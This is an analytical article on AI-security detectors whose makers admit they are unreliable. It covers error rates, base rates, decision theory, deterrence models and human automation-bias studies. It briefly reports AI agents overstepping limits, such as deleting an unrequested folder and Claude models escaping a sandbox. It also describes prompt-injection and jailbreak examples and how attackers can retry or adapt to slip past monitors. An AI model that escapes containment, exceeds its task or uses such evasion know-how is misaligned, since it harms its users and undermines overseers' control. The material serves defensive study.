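# Detectors openly declared unreliable: their design, labelling and effects

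## What these detectors are and how their errors are measured

In the security of AI systems, a detector is any rule, classifier or model that marks a text or an action as suspect. Companies place detectors between a chatbot and its users to catch requests for forbidden material. They also place them around AI agents, which are programs in which a language model reads files, browses the web and runs commands on someone's behalf. Every such detector misses some cases and raises some false alarms. Many makers admit this in a reliability statement, the words or figures they use to tell users how often the detector errs and on what.

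One example is Lasso Security's *Claude Hooks* (2026), a free add-on for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. In its demonstration, a user asks Claude Code to fetch a page from a local website. The page contains a hidden instruction to ignore what came before and explain how to build a bomb. After the fetch, but before the model reads the result, a script compares the page with a list of patterns, more than 50 by Lasso Security's count. It finds a match, grades it "high severity" and adds a warning to the text that goes to the model. The model still receives the page, because the tool warns but never blocks. Lasso Security keeps its lowest grade for patterns it considers weak signals, with a high risk of false alarms.

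Nous Research's *Security*, the documentation page on the safeguards of a personal AI agent called Hermes Agent, admits this more plainly. It says of a similar scanner, which checks project files before the model loads them, "These patterns are heuristics, not semantic intent detection." Heuristics here are rules of thumb that match wording, which is an uncertain guide to what the writer wanted.

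### What the detectors look for

A jailbreak is input meant to make a model produce what its developer forbids. For example, a user might tell a chatbot to play a character who has no rules, then ask the character for a nerve agent recipe.

In a prompt injection, the hostile instructions sit in content that the model reads, such as the web page in Lasso Security's demonstration, and are meant to divert the model from its user's task. Microsoft explains that this works because the model cannot tell its developer's instructions from those that arrive inside the data it has to summarise. Keeping strangers from messaging the agent does not help much. *Prompt injection*, a page in the documentation for OpenClaw, another AI agent, points out that an agent that takes messages only from its owner still reads web pages, emails and attachments that other people wrote.

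A model can misbehave without an attacker. For example, a user might ask an agent to tidy up some test files, and the agent might delete a folder of finished work that nobody mentioned. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain them, to complete a task.

These problems appear in different places. A jailbreak is in the user's message and an injection is in the fetched content, while deleting a folder looks suspect only to someone who knows what the user asked for. So the problems a detector can catch depend a good deal on the input it receives.

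### Four kinds of detector

Pattern rules check only the characters of a text. Lasso Security chose them because they run instantly, need no paid calls to a model, give the same result for the same input and are easy to audit. However, they can also flag harmless text about attacks. When Google searched web pages for injections in 2026, matching on popular attack phrases turned up mostly research papers, educational posts and security articles. Google therefore used its Gemini model to check whether the suspicious words belonged to the page's own narrative, then passed the matches to human reviewers. A rule can also test a number. The rule in NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection* uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, on the grounds that jailbreak attempts tend to be odd strings of words. The user sets the threshold.

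A small trained classifier is given the same text but learns its rule from labelled examples. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained several on just 694 texts, 504 of them hostile or harmful. One was DeBERTa, a language network far smaller than those behind chatbots. Unlike a list of phrases, such a classifier can take account of context, and it returns a score instead of a plain match. It also needs little computing power. Akinrele and Gowda could rerun their whole comparison on a laptop in about 40 minutes.

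The third kind is a full language model that acts as a judge. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes one that sees the user's goal, the action the agent proposes and the data that comes back. In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the agent also tries to wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient, and the judge flags the transfer. The judge can also flag a deletion that nobody requested, which a scan of the incoming text would miss. OpenAI measured a median delay of about 1.5 seconds with the judge's default model and four to six seconds with some others, and an agent may need a check at every step. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), a judge as capable as the model it watches can double the running cost. Smaller judges trained for the job cost less. *Constitutional Classifiers++*,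 by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), reports that Anthropic's first generation of such classifiers added about 23% to computing costs.

Probes avoid most of that expense by reading the watched model itself. As a language model processes a text it computes, for each token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. In the simplest version, for a text of *n* tokens with activations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probe multiplies each by a list of learned weights *w* and takes the average:

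*s* = (*w*·*x*₁ + … + *w*·*x*ₙ) / *n*

It converts *s* into a score between 0 and 1 and raises a flag if the score exceeds a set value. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, this arithmetic is the only extra computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes, which look for requests to help with cyberattacks, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model judge. Only someone with access to the model's internals can run a probe, so most customers of a commercial model cannot. Probes are also fragile on unfamiliar input. The ones that Kramár and colleagues trained on short texts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed the design.

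### Counting the errors

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the detector raises a flag. Any threshold will produce some errors because the scores of bad and harmless cases overlap. Kramár and colleagues note that a request to attack a computer system can look very much like one to defend it.

The table shows what would happen to 10,000 texts at three thresholds, assuming for illustration that 100 of them are bad. Akinrele and Gowda measured the rates for DeBERTa on harmful requests and ordinary instructions from sources absent from its training data.

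| Threshold | Bad, flagged | Bad, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34 | 66 | 99 | 9,801 | 25.6% |
| Middle | 52 | 48 | 495 | 9,405 | 9.5% |
| Loose | 59 | 41 | 990 | 8,910 | 5.6% |

The hit rate is the share of bad cases that the detector flags (52 of 100 in the middle row), and the miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share that it doesn't flag (48 of 100). The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it flags (495 of 9,900, or 5%). The base rate is how common bad cases are among everything the detector checks, here 1%.

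To judge a particular flag, a user needs the predictive value rather than any of these figures. The predictive value is the chance that a flag, or a silence, is correct at a given base rate. In the middle row, 52 of the 547 flags are correct (9.5%), as are 9,405 of the 9,453 silences (99.5%).

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and the ratio worsens as the threshold falls. Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one catches 18 more bad texts but adds 396 false alarms, about 22 for each extra catch. The next step catches seven more but adds 495 false alarms, about 71 for each. These figures are also optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda derived them from the test results afterwards, whereas an operator has to set the threshold in advance, using other data.

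A detector's hit rate also depends on the texts used to test it. At a 5% false alarm rate, DeBERTa caught 94% on texts from the same sources as its training data and 52% on unfamiliar texts. Akinrele and Gowda also tested a ready-made product, LLM Guard, whose results varied even more. On a standard set of injections, it did better at low false alarm rates than the homemade detectors they compared it with. On a set where the harmless texts contained suspicious-looking words, its hit rate at a 5% false alarm rate was 0.3%.

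A test can also mislead if bad cases are more common in it than in real use. OpenAI tested its judge on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them bad. With the default model, the judge caught 98.6% of the bad conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the good ones, so nearly every flag was right. If only one conversation in a thousand were bad, the same rates would make about one flag in eleven right.

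Developers push hard for low false alarm rates because most real traffic is harmless. Anthropic's first-generation classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues consider even that rate, along with the compute required, a limit on their use. One solution is to screen all traffic with a detector that uses little compute and pass whatever it flags to one that uses more. The first detector can then have a loose threshold, because its flags lead to a second check instead of an immediate refusal. In one such arrangement, about 10% of the traffic went on to the second stage.

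### Block, warn or log

When a detector flags something, the system around it can block the text or action, warn someone, or log the event and carry on. The consequences of each error depend on which of these the system does.

Hermes Agent uses one scanner in two of these ways. If a project file, which a stranger may have written, matches an injection pattern, the agent blocks it and gives the model a short notice instead. If the match is in the file where the user describes the agent's character, Hermes Agent logs a warning and loads the file as usual. Nous Research's reason is that this file may quote an attack phrase to warn the agent about it, and blocking the file would disable the user's own safety advice. Pydantic's *Prompt Injection Defender* lets developers who build their own agents choose how to handle flagged results. By default it passes every result through unchanged. Developers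 can add a function that records the flags, and they can change a single setting to make it replace high-risk results with a notice.

Warnings differ in who receives them. Lasso Security's goes to the model, so a person may never see it. Hermes Agent can show its warning to the user. When the agent proposes a command that matches a list of dangerous patterns, such as one that deletes a folder and everything in it, a second language model reviews it first by default. This model lets low-risk commands run, refuses clearly dangerous ones and sends doubtful ones to the user. The user can deny the command or allow it once, for the session or always. A user who picks "always" will not see that prompt again. If the user doesn't answer within five minutes, the command does not run.

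A false alarm therefore does the most damage when the detector blocks, because it stops legitimate work, and the least when the detector only logs. But a log prevents nothing unless somebody reads it in time, and blocking stops only what the detector recognises. A security boundary, by contrast, is a separation that the system enforces whatever the input contains. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* counts only the operating system's isolation as a boundary against a hostile model, and treats every scanner and approval prompt inside the agent as an aid against accidents.

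### How people respond to flags and to silence

When a person is in the loop, the outcome depends on how that person responds to the detector as well as on the detector's errors. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (Drnec, Marathe and colleagues, 2016), a review of psychological research on automation, describes two kinds of response. Compliance is acting on an alarm, as when the user sees the prompt about the folder and denies the deletion. Reliance is treating the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well, as when the user lets the agent work unwatched because no prompt has appeared all afternoon. Neither is a fault in itself. People who see many false alarms comply less, because they start to verify alarms before acting on them, while people who see many misses rely on the detector less and go back to watching for themselves.

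Automation bias and complacency are two forms of relying too much on an automated system. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, as when a user has a suspicious file open and approves it because the scanner raised no flag. Complacency is checking less than one should because an automated system is monitoring, as when the user never opens the file. Drnec and colleagues connect both with lapses of attention and report that both get worse under heavy workload. They prefer to study compliance and reliance, which an observer can count without guessing what someone was thinking.

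Daily use of a weak detector can teach people to doubt its alarms long before it teaches them to doubt that unflagged texts are fine. People discover a false alarm as soon as they look into it, but they discover a miss only if they notice the damage. In the middle row of the table, the detector misses nearly half of the bad texts, yet a user who spot-checked 100 unflagged texts would more likely than not find nothing wrong.

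Whether a detector that its own makers call unreliable makes a system safer depends on how many bad cases it finds that nobody else would have found, and on how much checking its users give up once it is installed. Nobody reads every page that an agent fetches, so a detector that catches 52 attacks in 100 can find some that would otherwise be missed. But if a careful reviewer had been catching 60 in 100 and stops looking because a detector is installed, the system catches fewer attacks than it did before. The effect may also depend on whether the makers' warning keeps users checking.

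## Theory: when a weak signal is worth having

In decision theory, a free signal cannot make an ideal decision-maker worse off on average, however noisy it is, because she can ignore it. Suppose a reviewer lets an AI agent's actions run unless she has a reason to look at one. If a detector's flag is a good enough reason, she looks and gains on average; otherwise she carries on as before and loses nothing.

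Philosophers usually credit the result to I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

The mathematics is short. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that an action is dangerous, and *V*(*p*) the best average payoff she can get given that estimate. Each of her options (run the action, check it, refuse it) has an average payoff that changes in a straight line as *p* changes. *V*(*p*) follows whichever line is highest, so it can bend upwards but never downwards. A detector that flags a share *q* of all actions replaces her single estimate with two, a higher one (*p*₁) after a flag and a lower one (*p*₀) after silence, and these average out to *p*. For a curve of this shape,

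*q*·*V*(*p*₁) + (1 − *q*)·*V*(*p*₀) ≥ *V*(*p*)

The left side is her average payoff with the detector and the right side is her payoff without it. The two are equal if the same option is best whether or not the detector raises a flag, in which case the detector is useless but harmless.

The statistician David Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) introduced an ordering of signals in which every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with the higher-ranked signal, whatever she stands to gain or lose. His *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) added that when there are only two possibilities, such as dangerous and harmless, the ranking depends only on the two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. A detector with fewer misses and no more false alarms is therefore better for every ideal user. Whether a lower threshold is an improvement usually depends on the base rate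 and on how much harm each error does.

Detectors in real use rarely meet the conditions behind these results. The user has to know the error rates and the base rate, and put as much effort into her own checking as she did before. Attackers must not change their behaviour because of the detector. Finally, the money and time spent on the detector must not have been able to provide a better defence if used elsewhere.

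### Users who misjudge the signal

Blackwell's theorem applies to people who know exactly how a signal relates to the facts. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) argue in *Value of Partial Information* that when people know this only in part, the signal's value also depends on their attitude to ambiguity, meaning odds they cannot determine. A reliability statement can supply some of the missing knowledge.

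People who have the figures may still overreact or underreact to a signal, and overreacting is more dangerous. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which an action earns 20 if things are good and loses 30 if they are bad, so it is worth taking only if the chance of good is above 60%. The chance starts at 50%, and a signal raises it to about 56%. Someone who reads the signal correctly does nothing. Someone who overreacts and puts the chance at 62.5% takes the action and loses about 1.9 on average each time. With higher stakes, the loss from overreacting can be arbitrarily large. Someone who underreacts ends up between her old estimate and the correct new one. She may miss an opportunity, but on average she never does worse than with no signal, a result that Whitmeyer credits to earlier work by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri.

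The main worry with a detector is that users will overreact by treating its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. So if users believe what the maker tells them, understating the detector's reliability is a safer mistake than overstating it. But users who discount a good detector too heavily get little benefit from it.

People who misread signals can do worse with more information. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 150 loan specialists to approve or deny loan applications. Some saw an AI's exact estimate of the risk, some saw only whether the AI's score was above a threshold, and some had no AI. When the threshold was the one Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory recommended, specialists who saw only that result were four percentage points more accurate than those who saw the exact estimate and six points more accurate than those without AI. An ideal decision-maker could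 not have gained from losing the exact estimate. This gives some support to detectors that show a plain flag instead of a score, although the specialists in this experiment knew nothing useful that the AI didn't, unlike a reviewer who knows what she asked an agent to do.

*Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment on how much people would pay for warnings of a bad event. Participants offered less for worse signals, but did not lower their offers enough. When the event was rare, they did not fully allow for the cost of extra false alarms. Attacks are rare in most traffic, so buyers of detectors may well make the same mistake.

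Economic theorists often ignore the cost of the detector. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007), for example, set it to zero in *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*. In practice, a team that spends a month tuning an injection scanner can't spend that month isolating the agent from the user's files. If isolation would have prevented more damage, the system ends up less safe than it could have been, even if the scanner catches something every day.

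### What a flag means when attacks are rare

Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to screen the agent's actions, has a published miss rate of 17% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%. The table applies these rates to 100,000 actions at two base rates to show the effect of the base rate.

| | 1 in 1,000 is dangerous | 1 in 100,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 100 | 1 |
| Dangerous actions flagged, on average | 83 | 0.83 |
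| Harmless actions flagged | about 400 | about 400 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 0.2% |
| Risk before the detector runs | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Risk after silence | 0.017% | 0.00017% |

At the higher base rate, the detector flags about 483 actions, of which 83 are dangerous. At the lower one, a reviewer has to go through about 480 flags to find one dangerous action. The results differ only because the base rates differ. In both columns, a flag multiplies the odds of danger by about 208 (83% divided by 0.4%), and the absence of a flag cuts them to about a sixth (17% divided by 99.6%).

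Stefan Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection, the use of software to watch computers for break-ins. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. If the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, about 67% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 70% of intrusions at the same false alarm rate, 58% would be correct. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, only about 2% would be correct, even if it caught every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits such software much more than the hit rate does.

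On Axelsson's figures, intrusions are so rare that an unflagged action is almost always safe, whatever the detector's hit rate. If a detector never flagged anything, the percentage of unflagged actions that were safe would be nearly as high. So when a maker reports that 99.9% of unflagged actions are safe, the user also needs to know what percentage of all actions are safe.

Axelsson expected a security officer faced with mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. But a detector with a low predictive value can still be useful. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in which acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Whether a signal is worth acting on depends on how the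 cost of a check compares with the cost of a missed attack.

Suppose that checking an action always reveals any danger. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous and there is no detector, checking every action is worthwhile only if catching one danger is worth more than 1,000 checks. With the detector, one flag in six is right, so checking the flagged actions is worthwhile once catching a danger is worth about six checks. Checking the unflagged actions is worthwhile only if catching a danger is worth more than about 5,900 checks. Anywhere between six and 5,900, the detector changes which actions the reviewer should check, so it has some value. If only 1 in 100,000 actions is dangerous, even the flagged actions aren't worth checking until catching a danger is worth about 480 checks. At five minutes a check, the reviewer would work about 40 hours for each dangerous action found.

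### How much checking a detector can displace

An ideal reviewer who benefits from a detector may still let more attacks through. Suppose the reviewer in the example counts each check as a loss of 1 unit and each missed attack as a loss of 2,000. Without the detector, she checks all 100,000 actions and misses nothing, for a total loss of 100,000 units. With it, she checks only the 483 flagged actions and misses 17 attacks, but her total loss falls to about 34,500 units, so using the detector is the right decision by her own measure.

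Whether a weak signal is an improvement depends on whose interests count, because in many workplaces a bad decision harms the organisation while the employee does the work of avoiding it. For this reason, *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026), a theoretical paper about people who receive AI advice and then decide how much more to find out, leaves out their effort when it judges the result. By this measure, advice can make decisions worse even when the person receiving it responds rationally.

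Athey, Bryan and Gans show in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an employer who needs staff to keep making an effort may have reason to invest less in an AI's reliability. Dell'Acqua provides some evidence for this effect in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which found that recruiters with a lower-quality AI spent more time assessing job applications and were more accurate than those with a better one.

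A short calculation gives the amount of checking that users can drop before a detector does more harm than good. Let a reviewer working alone catch a share *h* of the bad cases. A detector now catches a share *d* of them, and the reviewer catches a share *h*′ of those that are left. Together they catch *d* + (1 − *d*)·*h*′. This is better than the reviewer alone only if

*h*′ > (*h* − *d*) / (1 − *d*)

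For example, OpenAI once published a detector that caught 26% of AI-written text. If a detector with that hit rate joined a reviewer who used to catch 60% of bad cases, she would have to catch 46% of the bad cases it missed for the pair to match her earlier rate. If she caught only 40% of them, the pair would catch 56% of all bad cases, fewer than she had caught alone. The table gives the break-even for other combinations.

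| Detector catches | Reviewer alone caught 30% | Reviewer alone caught 60% | Reviewer alone caught 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 56% | 89% |
| 26% | 5% | 46% | 86% |
| 50% | none needed | 20% | 80% |

With a weak detector, a reviewer can relax only a little before the two together catch less than she used to catch alone. Careful reviewers can relax least, and one who used to catch 90% can hardly relax at all. If the detector catches more than she did, as one with a 17% miss rate would in the middle column, it beats her old performance even if she stops looking.

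The formula assumes that all bad cases are equally harmful, that false alarms have no downside and that attackers don't react. It also assumes that somebody stops every bad case the detector flags. If the reviewer dismisses one true flag in five because she has seen so many false ones, the break-even in the OpenAI example rises from 46% to 53%.

The overlap between what the detector and the reviewer catch matters even more. If the detector catches a random sample of the bad cases, an equally careful reviewer still catches 60% of the rest, and the pair catches 70 in 100. But a simple detector may well catch the obvious cases, which the reviewer would have found anyway. If all 26 of its catches are among the 60 she would have found alone, she can find only 34 of the remaining 74 by working as hard as before. That is 46%, the break-even rate, so the detector adds nothing, and if she relaxes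 at all, the pair catches fewer than she did alone. If the detector catches only cases that she would have missed, the pair can catch 86 in 100. A detector with a low hit rate is therefore most useful if it finds problems that people are bad at spotting, such as instructions hidden in a page that looks normal on screen.

### Repeated attempts

A hit rate describes one attempt, but an attacker who fails can often try again. If each try has a 17% chance of getting past the detector, and the tries are independent, the attacker has a better than even chance of getting through at least once in four tries, and about an 84% chance in ten (1 − 0.83¹⁰).

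Assuming that tries are independent overstates the risk when they resemble one another. Ten copies of one message amount to a single try against a pattern rule. Detectors also tend to be better at catching some kinds of attack than others. If a detector misses 2% of attacks for half of the kinds and 32% for the other half, its average miss rate is 17%. An attacker who picks one kind at random and sticks to it gets through at least once in ten tries about 58% of the time, compared with 84% if the tries were independent. The operator can also limit the number of tries. If a provider closes an account at the third flag, an attacker making independent tries at the 17% miss rate gets past the detector before then only 43% of the time, though he may be able to open another account.

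The error is in the opposite direction when attackers learn from failure. If an attacker learned enough from each failed try to raise the next one's chance of success by five percentage points, at least one of ten tries would succeed more than 99% of the time. Similarity between attempts can also hurt the defender when many systems share a detector. An instruction hidden on a popular web page may reach thousands of agents that run the same scanner, and if the scanner misses it once, it probably misses it everywhere. The average number of successful attacks may be no higher than with independent detectors, but far more can succeed at once.

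Multiplying the probabilities helps the defender if an attack needs several suspicious steps and a single flag is enough to stop it. If each of three steps has a 17% chance of going unnoticed, all three go unnoticed only 0.5% of the time, again assuming independence. Hopes for layered defences rest on the same arithmetic. An attacker who makes two independent attempts also sets off at least one flag 97% of the time, so a detector that cannot keep him out may still identify him to anyone who reads the log.

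### Attackers with something to lose

If an attacker can be punished, the risk of being identified may affect whether he attacks at all. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan modelled this decision in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture* (2005). They found that a detector pays for itself mainly by deterring attackers, and that one that isn't good enough can encourage them. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu set out a later version of the model in full, with a firewall added. The version with only a detector works as follows.

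A user who abuses a firm's systems gains *B*, and pays a penalty *P* if the firm catches him. The penalty is at least as large as the gain, so nobody profits from an intrusion that the firm discovers. The firm can investigate any user at a cost *c*. If the user has intruded, the investigation always reveals it and prevents or recovers damage worth *R*.

Without a detector, neither side can settle on a single policy. If the firm investigated everyone, nobody would hack and the firm would be wasting its money. If it investigated no one, everybody would hack. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing course, the firm investigates a share *B*/*P* of users, so that hacking exactly breaks even, and users hack with probability *c*/*R*, so that investigating does too.

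Now the firm installs a detector with hit rate *d* and false alarm rate *f*. If *d* is at least *B*/*P*, the threat of investigating flagged users is enough to make hacking unprofitable, and the firm can leave everyone else alone. The probability of hacking falls to

*c*·*f* / (*R*·*d* − *c*·(*d* − *f*))

If *d* is below *B*/*P*, hacking still pays even when the firm investigates every flagged user, so the firm has to look at some unflagged users as well. But the detector's silence makes those users seem safer than the average user did before. Investigating them is worth the cost only if hacking has become more common, and in equilibrium it does. Its probability rises to

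*c*·(1 − *f*) / (*R*·(1 − *d*) + *c*·(*d* − *f*))

For instance, suppose an investigation costs 1% of the damage it recovers. Without a detector, 1% of users hack. With a detector that has a hit rate of 83% and a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the share falls to about 0.005% if the hacker's gain is less than 83% of the penalty, but rises to 5.6% if the gain is more than that. In the second case, if an investigation recovers only half of the damage, the firm's combined losses from intrusions and investigations would be more than three times what they are without a detector.

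Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu separate the detector's effect on the firm's investigations from its effect on hackers' behaviour. The first always helps, because the firm can aim its investigations better. The second can add to this benefit or more than cancel it. For given detector settings, the detector has positive value if and only if *B*/*P* is no greater than the hit rate. The 2005 paper also shows that, in equilibrium, the chance of catching any particular hacker is *B*/*P* with or without the detector, so the firm gains from having fewer hackers.

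An earlier version of the model, in Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan's *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security* (2002), gives results more favourable to detectors than the condition alone suggests. It assumes that only some users are dishonest and that investigations can fail. Under most combinations of costs and benefits, the detector reduced the firm's losses or made no difference. Better detectors did harm under fewer combinations, but the harm was greater when they did. In the formula above, too, a weaker detector does less harm where detectors do harm. With a hit rate of 26% instead of 83%, the share of users who hack rises only from 1% to 1.3%, because the firm has less reason to rely on the absence of an alarm.

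The harm also depends on how the firm sets up the detector. In the 2005 model, a firm that chooses the best threshold for its circumstances never does worse than it would with no detector. It can lower the threshold until the hit rate passes *B*/*P*, though this produces more false alarms. To do this, the firm has to know how much hackers gain and what penalty they fear, which a company that installs a free scanner with its default settings is unlikely to know.

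For AI systems, the effect of a weak detector depends largely on whether the attacker faces a penalty. A chatbot provider can close a user's account, so some people who attempt jailbreaks have something to lose. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page usually has much less to fear. In the 2002 model, if hacking is worthwhile even when the firm investigates everyone, all dishonest users hack whether or not there is a detector. The detector can then only reduce losses or leave them unchanged, as it would for an ideal decision-maker facing attackers who don't react. The same is true when an agent deletes a folder because it misunderstood its task, since the risk of a penalty played no part in the mistake.

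In the model, hackers choose whether to attack but not how, so the hit rate stays fixed. This omission matters because an attacker who can adapt his method to the detector lowers the hit rate, and may push it below the level at which the detector deters anyone.

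## Studies of people working with imperfect detectors

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how much less people check for themselves once they have a detector, mostly in experiments with students in simplified cockpits and control rooms. They usually call the detector an aid, and define its reliability as the share of all its outputs, both alarms and silences, that are correct.

### Errors of omission and commission

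*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. It tested for two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to notice a problem because the computer did not report it. In an error of commission, a person follows the computer's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence.

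Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, appears to detail the same experiment. Eighty students each made eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched gauges for readings in the red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, it missed six and gave wrong directions for another six. Skitka told this group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always right.

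On average, the students with the aid missed 2.44 (41%) of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without it missed 0.18 (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of the six wrong directions, and nearly a quarter followed all six, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one.

Even so, the aided group did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7. According to the abstract of the 1999 paper, people without the aid outperformed those with it. The NASA figures support this for the events that the aid got wrong, but not for the task as a whole. People with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If people behaved the same way with a worse aid, the gains and losses would cancel out at a reliability of about 80%. This estimate treats all events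 as equally important, which a pilot would not.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they still missed many of the events it failed to announce. People can therefore doubt a detector without adequately checking for events it misses. Students with higher estimates of how often the aid gave wrong directions made somewhat fewer errors of both kinds, but this may only mean that careful students noticed more of its mistakes. Everyone in the aided group heard the same warning, so the experiment can't show whether the warning helped; that would require experiments that vary what users are told.

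Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, found that people also tended to follow wrong advice in a harder task. They analysed data from 126 people recruited online, who steered a ship on a screen and tried to identify which of six other ships was following or hunting them. Working alone, participants were right about half the time. With an aid that highlighted the most likely suspect and was right on 87% of trials, they were right 75% of the time. When the aid was wrong, they still agreed with it 71% of the time.

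Some of that agreement may have been honest error, because a trial that misled the aid could also mislead a person who was watching closely. Participants also rejected good advice. Based on the averages that Patton and colleagues give, they overruled the aid on about 13 trials in 100, and the aid had been right on roughly nine of those 13. They would have scored higher by always following it. But they had relied on the aid without learning from it, and when the researchers took it away for the last two trials, they did worse than they had at the beginning.

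Both research groups tested remedies. Patton and colleagues gave half of their participants a line of text explaining why the aid suspected a particular ship. These participants trusted the aid slightly more, but the explanation didn't significantly affect their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. In a further experiment, Skitka had 144 students work alone or in pairs, and for half of them added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's directions. Neither the prompt nor working in pairs reduced either kind of error. Telling students that they must verify every direction didn't help significantly either. A short lesson about the two kinds of error cut the number of wrong directions followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but didn't significantly affect omissions.

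None of Skitka's remedies made people better at noticing what the aid had missed. One likely reason is that an alarm or a direction can prompt people to remember the lesson, but nothing happens on the screen when a detector misses something.

### Where the attention goes

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review that many later researchers have used as a starting point, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) explain both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. They found it among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. They also doubted that training or instructions could overcome automation bias.

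Eye-tracking studies support this account. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reports that people who missed a machine's failures had spent less time looking at the part of the screen that would have revealed them. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem. In an experiment that varied workload, the machine's reliability affected complacency only when people also had other tasks.

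A poor detector keeps its users only partly alert. Merritt and colleagues describe an experiment in which people caught more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, but even with the least reliable version they caught fewer than people doing the job by hand.

Not checking a machine that seldom fails can be a sensible use of time, as it is for the ideal reviewer who checks only flagged actions. Some researchers therefore call behaviour complacent only if a person checks less than the best strategy would require, whatever the outcome. By that standard, the reduced checking by Skitka's students is hard to justify. They kept the marker on its target no better with the aid than without it, and they found the work just as hard, so checking less did not improve their performance on the task that took most of their attention.

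### What false alarms and misses do

The distinction between compliance and reliance comes from the psychologist Joachim Meyer. He found signs of it in an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). In the simplest version of the theory, false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance. Psychologists call the loss of compliance the "cry wolf" effect, after a 1984 book by Shlomo Breznitz.

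Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's 2006 report *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, which preceded a 2007 journal article, tested whether the two effects are separate. Thirty-two students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. In half of the 80 trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the students had to report it. One group had no aid, another had a perfect one, and the other two had aids that were right 60% of the time. One of these unreliable aids announced all 40 failures but raised 32 false alarms. The other raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told each group which sort of mistake to expect.

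Students whose aid missed some failures behaved much as the simple theory predicts. They acted on every alarm but did not assume that all was well when there was no alarm. They watched the gauge themselves and caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but this made their tracking worse.

The false alarms did more harm than the misses. Students whose aid gave false alarms acted on 93% of the true alarms and 35% of the false ones, so they were clearly checking the gauge. Their tracking was also poor before any alarm had sounded, although they had no need to look at the gauge then because this aid never missed a failure. The false alarms had made them distrust the aid even when it was silent. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than either the unaided students or those whose aid missed failures. The tracking scores of the two groups with faulty aids did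 not differ significantly, which is unsurprising with about eight people in each.

Meyer and others later found the same asymmetry in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014). The reliability of an aid's silences did not affect how people responded to its alarms, but false alarms affected both that response and people's willingness to relax when there was no alarm.

Dixon's students caught 95% and Skitka's caught 59%, but they worked under different conditions. Skitka's aid announced 94 events in 100, and its misses were too rare to keep anyone watching. Dixon's aid missed four failures in five, in a task where a failure occurred every minute on average. After each trial, the screen also flashed red or green to show whether the student had been right. Users of an AI security tool get no such signal and seldom discover a miss, so they are likely to watch about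 as closely as Skitka's students did.

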